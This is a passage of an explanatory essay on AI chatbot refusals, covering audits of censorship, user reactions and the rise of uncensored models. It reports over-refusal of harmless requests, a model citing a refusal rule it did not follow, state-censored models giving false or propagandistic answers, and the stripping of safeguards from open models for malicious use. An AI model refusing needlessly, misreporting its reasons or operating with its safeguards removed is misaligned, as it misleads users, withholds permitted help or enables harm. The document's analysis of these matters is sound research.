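A more basic objection is that a language model has no single true character underneath its training. It can continue a text in the voice of a kind person, a cruel one or a customer service agent, because its training text contains all of them. Further training makes it usually respond as one of these characters, the careful assistant. A user who steers the model away from the assistant gets a different character, not a more authentic one. One critic compares the characters to the shadows an object casts from different angles, none of which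 is the object itself.

This objection only removes the reason for trusting one character's account of itself over another's. It doesn't settle whether a model could be conscious, and the other characters can still be harmful. If users can easily get a model to behave in a hostile way, developers have a safety problem whether or not the hostility reflects its true self.

People who see refusals as censorship are right that training changes what models say about themselves. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed much of the effect of safety training from three small Google and Meta models. They asked the original and altered versions to rate from 0 to 10 how much various things have minds, and also asked the models about themselves.

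When the effect of safety training was removed, the models rated their own consciousness about 2.1 points higher on average and their agency about 2.9 points higher. They performed no better or worse on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want or believe. Developers can therefore discourage a model from claiming to have a mind without making it worse at understanding people.

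Kim and colleagues also examined two patterns inside Meta's model, one associated with safety and the other with attributing minds to things. The patterns were almost unrelated before this training and partly opposed afterwards, as if the model had learned to treat talk of nonhuman minds as unsafe.

But the altered models also attributed more mind to things other than themselves. Their ratings rose by about 2.1 points for technology such as robots, 2.3 points for natural things such as the ocean, and 1.6 points for animals. They were also much more likely to express belief in God. Anyone who takes the altered model's claim to be conscious as a confession needs to explain why its higher rating for the ocean shouldn't be taken the same way. It seems more likely that the training had suppressed a broad tendency to attribute minds to things, and that removing the training's effect restored it.

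Kim and colleagues point out a pattern that doesn't quite fit this explanation. The altered models rated technology higher and animals lower than did 500 Americans who answered the same questions. If the models were simply imitating people, one would expect them to favor animals. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models are biased towards things like themselves, which may point to some self-reference, but this falls well short of evidence of consciousness. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, so the results may not apply to those.

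Nobody knows how to establish whether a model is conscious, so a developer that trains a model not to claim consciousness is not hiding a known fact. Kim and colleagues defend this training, arguing that such claims could encourage delusions in vulnerable users. But a model that flatly denies being conscious also claims more than anyone knows. Kim and colleagues also worry that the training affects more than it needs to, making models less willing than people to attribute minds to animals and perhaps less able to discuss religion. Critics can fairly complain that viewpoints are lost on these subjects, even if no hidden self is being silenced.

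### Trust in a chatbot's other answers

A refusal could make people trust a chatbot's other answers less, because they think it hides things, or more, because they think it answers only when it is sure. The increase in trust would resemble the implied truth effect, in which putting warnings on some headlines makes people more likely to believe the headlines without warnings.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, came closest to testing this. They showed 599 people in the United States a chatbot's responses to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The chatbot answered every question for one group and refused two or four questions for the others, with or without a reason. Half of the answers it gave were true and half were false.

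People disliked the refusals, but the refusals had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the chatbot's other answers were, whether it refused often or rarely. They also made no difference to the chatbot's overall rating, which covered qualities such as competence and trustworthiness.

The exception was people with a high need for closure, meaning they strongly prefer definite answers to uncertainty. They rated a chatbot that never refused about 0.4 points higher, on a five-point scale, than one that sometimes refused. But refusals didn't make them doubt the chatbot's other answers either. They were somewhat worse than other people at telling true answers from false ones, whether or not the chatbot ever refused.

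This is only partly reassuring, because the refusals weren't about safety. The chatbot said it couldn't answer, and either gave no reason or said it had found too little information or conflicting information. Neither reason suggests that someone has forbidden the answer. Nahar and colleagues also left out polarizing topics such as politics and religion, where people are most likely to suspect a hidden motive. Because the questions came in random order, the experiment also couldn't test whether people judged an answer differently just after a refusal.

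The experiment also shows why satisfaction is a poor measure of belief. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Votes on websites where people compare chatbots also tend to penalize refusals, but they have the same limitation, because a person can dislike a refusal and still trust the chatbot, or enjoy an answer without entirely believing it.

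Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5 when the chatbot refused two questions. When it refused four, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Since 1.9 is still low, an explanation seems only to make an occasional refusal less irritating.

People's beliefs about a chatbot's motives may matter more than its refusals. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Those who had first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party changed their minds less than those who had read a neutral message.

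No one in that experiment was refused an answer, but the result makes the feared loss of credibility more plausible. People who think a chatbot refused because it lacked information may keep trusting its other answers, as Nahar and colleagues' participants did, while those who suspect political bias may resist accurate corrections on other subjects too. No one has tested how often real safety refusals lead people to suspect such bias.

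## What audits find that models withhold

Whether people are right to be suspicious of a refusal depends partly on how often chatbots hide things. Researchers measure this with audits, in which they put the same requests to several models and record the responses. The results vary widely by subject and model. In one audit, leading models refused fewer than one in a thousand requests to discuss controversial books. In another, a Chinese model refused more than half of the questions about Chinese politics.

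### How an audit works

Auditors write a set of prompts and send it to every model, usually through the interface for software developers (the API) rather than the chatbot's app. Careful auditors send each prompt repeatedly because responses vary by chance. Some also translate the prompts, or send them again weeks later to see whether the responses have changed. Auditors then classify each response as an answer, a refusal or, in some audits, an answer that omits something important.

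Auditors have to judge what counts as a refusal, and they do it differently, so refusal rates from different audits are only roughly comparable. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, searched short responses for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, counted a satirical poem as a refusal if it contained no criticism of its target. Noels and colleagues had a second language model compare each response with a Wikipedia page. One reply it coded as a refusal began with Gemini explaining that there were two famous men named Michael Collins.

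### Chinese models on Chinese politics

The clearest evidence of models withholding true information comes from China. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and regulators check how it answers political questions.

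Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They put each question to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

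Some of the answers Chinese models did give were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Models also make things up when their training data contains little about a subject, so not every false answer is a cover-up. But a user who knew nothing about Liu would have been worse off with this answer than with a refusal.

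Pan and Xu considered whether something other than government rules could explain the gap. If the cause were censored Chinese training text, the same models should refuse much less often in English. They refused less in English, but the difference was small compared with the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were simply less capable, or built for different customers, they should also do badly on milder political topics, but on 30 such topics the gap was much smaller. ChatGLM, the only one of the four released before the rules took effect, refused least, although its academic origins might also explain that. Pan and Xu say none of this proves the rules caused the refusals, but no other explanation fits as well.

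Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a separate audit, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles word for word. DeepSeek refused to repeat 31% of the articles on subjects sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced one calling the island an "inalienable part of China".

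Some models from outside China also censor in ways that favor their home country. Noels and colleagues asked models to describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

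Noels and colleagues also found that Wenxiaoyan, another Baidu model, seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but often left out information. The evidence is thin, because they counted an omission only when at least 80% of the models had mentioned the point, and just 9 of the 57 figures born in China met that threshold for alleged or opposed crimes. Most of the models were also Western, so some apparent omissions may be disagreements.

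### Protest flyers against foreign leaders

The Oversight Board's results suggest that this problem affects users of American chatbots too. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. (Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and the Board says Meta had no role in the research.) The Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

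For each country, the Board picked four targets, such as the president or the government as a whole. It asked every model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, three yes-or-no opinions, and two pieces that justified or depicted violence. It sent each request five times, in English and from an address in Australia, and collected 13,524 responses.

The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16% respectively, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%. Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast never refused these requests. The gap appeared only for this kind of request. For both groups of countries, the models refused 41% of requests for an opinion and more than 90% of requests involving violence.

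Some of the reasons models gave for refusing were misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, in one case on the grounds that it did not target "any political figure, regardless of country". It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. A user who saw only the Turkish refusal could not have known that the model didn't follow the rule it cited.

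Models may have learned about foreign speech laws in training, and Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the king. But these laws can't explain every refusal. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about its leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive countries. China's claim to Taiwan seems a more likely reason. Models may also have learned that protest is dangerous in some countries. When they advised against protesting, they mentioned risk in 57% of their explanations for restrictive countries and 12% for permissive ones. Those warnings would make sense for someone living in a restrictive country, but the requests came from Australia.

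A user who is refused a flyer about the king of Thailand misses a piece of advocacy, not a fact about him. These refusals are good evidence that models treat governments unequally, but much weaker evidence that models hide the truth. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that AI companies contacted by the Associated Press did not immediately reply to the findings.

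### Abortion, Israel and banned books

Refusals are much rarer on subjects that Americans argue about. Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman that repeats the same audit every two weeks. It uses 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 topics, most of which come from the list that the Pew Research Center uses for its opinion surveys. From July to September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 3.9% of the articles, and GPT-5, which replaced it as OpenAI's leading model in August, refused 1.2%.

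GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in about 70% of its refusals. Length often doesn't explain these refusals, since the model repeated longer articles on more than 380 occasions. One article it refused as too long and complex was about the persecution of Uyghurs in China.

Repeating an audit is useful mainly because it can catch changes that companies don't announce. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1 went from refusing 20% of the articles on Israel's global image to refusing 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing 20% of the articles on abortion, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills.

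The 20% amounted to two articles, and GPT-5 refused them over medical procedures and dosages, not anybody's opinion, although the timing looks suspicious. Dai and colleagues then sent some articles another 100 times. GPT-4.1 refused one about anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had never refused it before, so a single run can be very misleading. The new refusals suggest that the model had become more cautious about the whole subject rather than biased toward one side.

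Models hardly ever refuse to answer questions about books that people have tried to remove from American schools and libraries. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) compared 200 of these books with 200 similar ones that nobody had formally challenged. Six models, two of them Chinese, were each asked 17 questions about every book. They refused 30 times in 40,800 responses, and 27 of those refusals were about the challenged books.

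Yu and colleagues argue that models now use warnings in place of refusals. They found cautionary phrases in 45% of the responses about challenged books and 33% of the responses about the other books. But they detected warnings by searching for words such as "explicit", and the largest difference came from a prompt asking why a book had been challenged. A model that accurately reports a parent's complaint would use such words even if it gave no warning.

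One-sided refusals would be more troubling than warnings. In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, Fabio Motoki and colleagues reported that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to produce content representing some mainstream perspectives, citing concerns about misinformation and bias. The size and direction of its political lean varied by subject. People whose views a chatbot refuses to express have a fair complaint, even if it isn't hiding any facts.

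### Four reasons for withholding

Auditors count refusals without always distinguishing the reasons for them. At least four different things can produce the same response.

| Reason | Example from the audits | Is the withheld material true? |
|---|---|---|
| State censorship, which a government requires | DeepSeek declines to say who Liu Xiaobo was | Often, and hiding it is the purpose |
| Company caution, to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity | GPT-5 won't repeat an article naming people accused of sexual misconduct | Partly, since some allegations may be false |
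| Over-refusal, by mistake | OpenAI's checking program flags an article on Joe Biden's family as violent because it describes a fatal car crash | Usually, but nobody meant to hide it |
| Refusal of a real hazard | Most models won't argue that violence against a leader is justified | Not usually here, though a weapon recipe would be |

Of the four, only state censorship closely fits the idea that refusals conceal the truth, because its purpose is to keep people from learning something true. Cautious companies can also withhold true statements, but not because they are true. Models that over-refuse withhold plenty of accurate material, but it is usually easy to find elsewhere. Developers who withhold hazardous information, such as the nerve-agent recipe, do so openly.

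The categories overlap. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions near the wall praise Mao Zedong. If so, a system built for state censorship made an ordinary mistake. The violence filter that flagged the Biden article also flagged a page on human rights violations in Turkmenistan. Someone who saw only that refusal could easily have suspected a political motive.

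Someone who suspects deliberate concealment when a Chinese model refuses a question about Chinese dissidents is probably right. GPT-5 seldom refuses questions about American controversies, and when it does, the refusal is more likely to come from caution or error than from concealment. The audits are more useful for judging the motive behind a refusal than for judging whether the refusal is evidence for a particular claim.

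That is because of how auditors choose their material. The texts that models are asked to repeat in AI Watchman come from an encyclopedia, so nearly all of them are accurate, and so are nearly all the ones the models refuse. To calculate the likelihood ratio described earlier, an auditor would also have to test false claims on the same subjects, which none of these audits did. Suppose GPT-5 refused 1% of accurate texts and, to invent a figure, 10% of inaccurate ones. The ratio would be 0.1, and a refusal would be fairly strong evidence that a text was false. A gap like this is plausible, because GPT-5's stated reason for refusing an article was sometimes that it couldn't verify the claims in it.

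### The case against refusing lawful requests

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) make the free-expression case in *That Violates My Policies*, a report from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. They accept that companies face regulation, reputational risk, and people who want to use chatbots for crime, and they call safeguards "both natural and necessary". But they object to restrictions that are vague or broader than their purpose requires.

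Their argument starts from the fact that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots to research, write and learn. If models refuse lawful subjects or favor certain viewpoints, the companies that make them influence which opinions people can easily explore and express, and one set of opinions may become orthodoxy without anyone having argued for it. Users can't challenge this effectively, because no company discloses the data and human ratings it uses to teach a model what counts as harmful.

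The think tank judges companies by international human rights law, under which a restriction on speech must be clear, serve a legitimate aim and be no broader than necessary. It acknowledged in its first report on the subject, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, that these standards do not apply directly to private companies. But they give critics a more precise complaint than "censorship". A company that bans "disinformation" without defining it fails the requirement of clarity, even if none of its refusals are unreasonable.

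Other advocates go further. FIRE, an American civil liberties group, criticizes "Preemptive Safetyism", meaning attempts to block speech before anyone creates it. It argues that laws should punish people who use AI for fraud or harassment, not keep AI away from controversial politics. In Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*, the policy consultant Caroline De Cock compares a private chatbot conversation to jotting ideas in a notebook. On that view, rules designed for social media posts are too strict for chatbots, because nobody else sees the answer unless the user publishes it.

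Developers have mostly responded by making their models less restrictive. When The Future of Free Speech tested six chatbots for its first report, in February 2024, the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, according to an extract on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The chatbots were also often willing to argue only one side of an issue. In 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent 512 lawful but controversial prompts to eight newer models and found that outright refusals had become rare. Alibaba's Qwen3 was the main exception. Some models would still write an argument for a position but not a social media post promoting it, and some argued against the position they were asked to defend.

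Developers also have reasons for the limits that remain. They risk accusations of bias if their models give political opinions, so companies such as Anthropic train and test theirs for even-handedness. A commenter on De Cock's article argued that free speech includes a company's freedom to choose what it says. Openness also carries risks. xAI's Grok 4 came first in the think tank's ranking, but in the Oversight Board's tests the related Grok 4 Fast produced satire depicting or endorsing violence against political leaders and institutions in 35% of cases, more than any other model.

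The critics have a strong case when a company refuses to present one side of an argument, cites a rule it doesn't follow, or won't explain what its rules mean. Their case is weaker when they treat every refusal as a loss. The principle that restrictions should be proportionate also doesn't settle hard cases, such as whether a model should repeat drug dosages from a public encyclopedia.

### Motives and everyday use

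Auditors can see what a model does, but not why it does it. The Oversight Board could not tell whether its results came from biased training text, later training or decisions to avoid trouble with governments. In a study in *Nature* that Tang describes, American researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition. The researchers traced such differences to training text that governments had shaped, but found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

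Motive matters legally as well as morally. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy against companies that "surreptitiously" train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. In *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), Clay Calvert says that the policy's premise is speculative but that the Oversight Board found a real problem. An audit could identify the distortion, but showing that a company intended it would require internal documents or testimony. The Board wants companies to publish the requests they receive from governments, which would at least help outsiders distinguish state pressure from accident.

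Audits also provide little evidence about what ordinary users encounter. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to recite a Wikipedia article or write a limerick about the House of Lords, and auditors deliberately choose subjects on which they expect trouble. Most audits bypass the apps that people use, where companies may add further filters. The Oversight Board switched off the optional filters of the cloud services it used. Pan and Xu tried some Chinese chatbots by hand and found censorship that their main audit couldn't detect, such as Ernie Bot ending a conversation and erasing it from the user's history.

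The apps could therefore be stricter than the audits suggest, yet the average user, who mostly asks about other things, may rarely see a refusal. Measuring how often the apps refuse in practice would require a representative sample of real conversations, which only the companies have.

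## Whether refusals drive people to models that do not refuse

People who dislike a refusal can vote against it where a website lets them, abandon the conversation, or take the question to another model. Researchers have measured the first two reactions in large records of real conversations. Nobody seems to have tracked people from one chatbot to another after a refusal, so the evidence on switching is mostly counts of uncensored models. These counts are little help in estimating how many people use the models or explaining why.

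### How often refusals lose a vote

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. The analysis covered 49,938 comparisons. Pasch labeled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a program that classified the rest. It separated ethical refusals, which decline for reasons of safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, such as a model explaining that it can't look up today's gold price. (Pasch calls both refusals, although a model that lacks an ability isn't withholding anything.)

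| Response | Share of all responses | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal cut a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after controlling for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their answers. The difference could mean that people resent being judged, but it could also reflect the questions. If one model refuses because it can't look up the gold price and its rival gives a figure anyway, that figure may be made up, and a voter who notices might well prefer the refusal.

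Voters minded an ethical warning much less than a refusal, as long as the answer followed. Zheng and colleagues similarly found in the laboratory that partial help annoys people less than a flat refusal. Longer ethical refusals also won more often than shorter ones, with the win rate rising about 9 points for each standard deviation of extra length.

Many of the refusals look unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation program, which checks text for harmful content, did not flag 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. Some of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged requests and 11% on flagged ones, rising to 15% for requests about illegal activity. Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly harmful. That may be true, but a rival model is also more likely to refuse a harmful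 request, and a refusal is much more likely to win against another refusal than against an answer.

Voting takes no effort, and the voter already has the other answer on the screen. Someone who wanted a joke will choose the response that contains one, even if they don't feel strongly about the refusal or suspect the company behind it.

### Competition between strict and lax providers

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website, by then called LMArena, to study how refusals affect competition. They estimated a discrete choice model, a statistical model used to infer from people's choices how much they value different features of a product. It covers whether people make a safe or a risky request, and which AI model they decide gives the best response, given that it might refuse.

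In the simplest kind of discrete choice model, each option has a score, and the chance that someone picks A over B is

*e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict provider's answers score one point higher than a lax provider's, and that people choose the strict provider 73% of the time on safe requests. The strict provider refuses half of risky requests, and each refusal lowers its score by four points. Its average score on risky requests therefore falls by two points, to one point below the lax provider's, and people choose it 27% of the time. If one request in ten is risky, people choose the strict provider 68% of the time overall.

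If a regulator makes the lax provider refuse as often as the strict one, both lose two points on risky requests. The strict provider then regains its advantage and takes 73% of the whole market.

Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates from real votes support the same conclusion. Proprietary models, which companies keep under their own control, gave better responses and held larger market shares than open models, but refused more often. Their refusals let weaker open models compete for risky requests, which made the market less concentrated. Requiring every provider to follow the same rules could therefore strengthen the largest companies.

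In the invented example, the better provider loses only five points of market share by being strict, because most requests are safe. The actual loss depends on how common risky requests are and how easily people switch. LMArena makes switching effortless by showing two answers side by side, whereas a paying customer may tolerate some refusals from a model that writes better code. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that a growing share of firms use several models, but most still do the bulk of their work with one.

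### Whether people leave the conversation

The best evidence that refusals change what people do comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. Whether a model refuses a request depends partly on chance, and Kireyev used this as a natural experiment. The study tested whether people who got a refusal were less likely to send another message than people who got an answer to a nearly identical request, adjusting for each request's content and risk.

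The data came from two public collections of conversations and covered 15 models, some of which appeared with two different groups of users. Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it made no clear difference.

The effect was largest, at 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It was 13.4 points for the version released that November and 9.8 for the one released in January 2024. The effect also varied with the users. When GPT-4o refused, it lost 7.6 points among general users but only 2.9 in a sample chosen to include more risky requests.

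Kireyev also found that people who got a refusal from Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue than people who got an answer. After adjustment, the gap was 3 points, small enough to be chance. Most of the original gap had nothing to do with the refusal, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies.

Some people keep trying after a refusal. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

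Someone who leaves a conversation may return the next morning, so leaving doesn't show that the company has lost them. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failure to make progress. This suggests that one bad experience can be enough, but the figure leaves out customers who had the same experience and stayed. The method also works badly for the strictest models. One version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, refused 68% of risky requests, which left too few answered ones for comparison.

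The overall effect on a provider may be small. If a model refuses 2.7% of requests on ethical grounds, as models did in Pasch's data, and each refusal lowers the chance that the conversation continues by 7.6 percentage points, then about 2 in every 1,000 conversations end early because of a refusal. This estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of users, both of which probably contain a larger share of enthusiasts and testers than the general public does.

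### How many uncensored models there are

Most uncensored models end up on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing openly released models, including those of Meta, Google and Alibaba.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the site for names, tags and descriptions suggesting that someone had removed a model's safeguards. By September 2025, 1,303 accounts had published 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) that matched the search. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these may be fiction-writing models with intact safeguards. But Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models on unsafe requests, and on average they complied at least partly with 80%, compared with 19% for five unaltered models.

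10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story published by WYSU. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, started from a much broader search.

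| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WYSU | 2024 | Models altered by one method | About 600 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | August 2025 | Models with any apparent link to uncensoring | 17,104 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching search terms, after filtering | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies | 8,164 |
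| WYSU | May 2026 | Models altered by one method | Over 6,000 |

Hugging Face had 2,669,509 public model repositories on February 28, 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). The originals and copies that 10a Labs found, together with 547 models made by merging others, make up just under half of 1% of that total. Their share of chatbot models must be higher, because the site also hosts models for other tasks, such as generating images and recognizing speech.

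Download figures also suggest a small share. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, while one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Nobody has measured uncensored models' share of open-model use, but a few percent at most seems plausible. Their share of all chatbot use would be much smaller, since most people use the large companies' own services.

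### Why downloads overstate users

Hugging Face counts how often people and programs download a model, not how many people use it. A developer who tries ten uncensored models on three computers adds 30 downloads. Anyone who runs a model on rented machines may download it again each time they start a new machine. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, lists bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads as reasons the totals are inflated, especially for small models. Researchers such as Sokhansanj, who had to download the models to test them, also add to the totals.

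Download counts can also understate use. Hugging Face had no download figures for 837 of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories, and people can get models from other websites or from each other. A company can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Sokhansanj thinks this is rare for uncensored models, having found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers rent access to models from many companies. *The ATOM Report* argues that downloads still track other measures of use well enough to show broad trends, so the growth in uncensored models is probably real even if nobody can convert it into a number of people.

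### Companies that sell models on this promise

Venice.ai offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and others that it advertises as uncensored. According to 10a Labs, Venice commissioned one of the uncensored models from a well-known independent developer and reports that it refuses only 2.2% of the time. Venice charges developers $0.20 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one designed for role-play. It also sells uncensored image generators for sexual content.

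Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, promises AI that "doesn't say no". At the end of August 2026, it launched an altered version of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). The startup advertises it for cyberattack work and for testing other AI systems, but the model still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

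Wright thinks Abliteration is targeting developers annoyed by oversensitive safeguards, particularly Anthropic's. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Kireyev and Vitorino's model predicts this kind of dissatisfied customer, though a new product shows only that somebody expects to find buyers. Neither company presents its models mainly as a source of suppressed facts, at least in these accounts.

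### Why people want uncensored models

People run these models on their own computers, where nobody can see what they ask, so researchers have to infer motives from what developers build and what users say. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each.

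**Fiction and sex.** Only 92 of the applications, about 6%, were specifically for sexual role-play or stories. This probably understates the demand, because people can use a general chatbot for this too, and Venice's separate role-play model suggests that some will pay for it. Not all role-play is sexual or needs an uncensored model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026) reports that role-playing games accounted for 58% of the text in the role-play category on OpenRouter, which had almost no uncensored models.

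Security work is the clearest case of people leaving because of over-refusals, since the refusals obstruct lawful work. Security professionals attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and a cautious model may refuse to help. WYSU quotes a researcher who says police might also use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks.

10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. This category overlaps with the security tools, and the same program can serve a criminal or a professional tester. A language model sorted the applications, without checks against human judgments. WYSU also describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an uncensored model about explosives. Such cases are alarming but can't show how common criminal use is.

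Privacy explains why people run models at home better than it explains why they choose uncensored ones. An unaltered open model on someone's own computer keeps their conversations away from any company just as well as an uncensored one does. The desire for privacy and the desire to avoid refusals may combine when someone wants to discuss sex or drug use privately and the ordinary model keeps refusing.

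Of the accounts that had produced original uncensored models, 61% had published only one. That looks more like experimenting out of curiosity than meeting a lasting need, although people who download models may differ from people who make them.

**Objections to control.** *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, recorded 34 instances of comments about censorship. In 26, people argued that models shouldn't be censored, and one of them claimed that uncensored models reason better. In the other eight, people said uncensored models represent humanity more accurately, "in both good and bad". Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created a tool for altering models, told NPR that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which produces a "stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that the powerful will keep unrestricted models for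 themselves.

Weidmann's complaint is about legitimacy. Neither he nor the forum commenters quoted in the study say that a refusal shows the withheld answer to be true. The claim that uncensored models are more accurate comes closest, but it is about what people are like in general, not a fact a company is hiding.

The belief that refusals hide the truth therefore probably explains only a small part of the demand for uncensored models. In most of the identifiable uses, people want a model to do something, such as write a sex scene or attack a test network, and they already know why an ordinary model would refuse. People looking for hidden truths could be among the users of general chatbots. If one in ten of those chatbots existed for that purpose, a proportion invented for illustration, that tenth would make up about 4% of the applications.

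Versions of Chinese models with the political limits removed are an exception, because the answers those limits withheld are often true. Chinese models accounted for 55% of new uncensored repositories in the second quarter of 2025, up from 1% in early 2024, but this isn't evidence of interest in Chinese politics. 10a Labs attributes the rise mainly to the wide availability of Alibaba's models.

Counts of uncensored models may also miss the people who do suspect a cover-up. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is hiding the truth about vaccines can, without installing anything, ask a more permissive chatbot such as Grok or go back to a search engine or a sympathetic website. An uncensored model would refuse fewer of their questions, but removing refusals adds no knowledge. The altered models that Sokhansanj tested also wrote disinformation more readily.

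### Cause or coincidence

Uncensored models multiplied between early 2024 and 2025, the same period in which The Future of Free Speech found that chatbots had largely stopped refusing its prompts. The growth does not seem to have slowed as refusals became rarer, as it should have if stricter refusals were its main cause.

The timing fits changes in supply better. Sokhansanj found that new uncensored models tended to arrive in waves after companies released new open models. According to 10a Labs, the number of original uncensored models published rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in November 2025. Applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and their growth sped up several months before the tool appeared, when models became easier to install.

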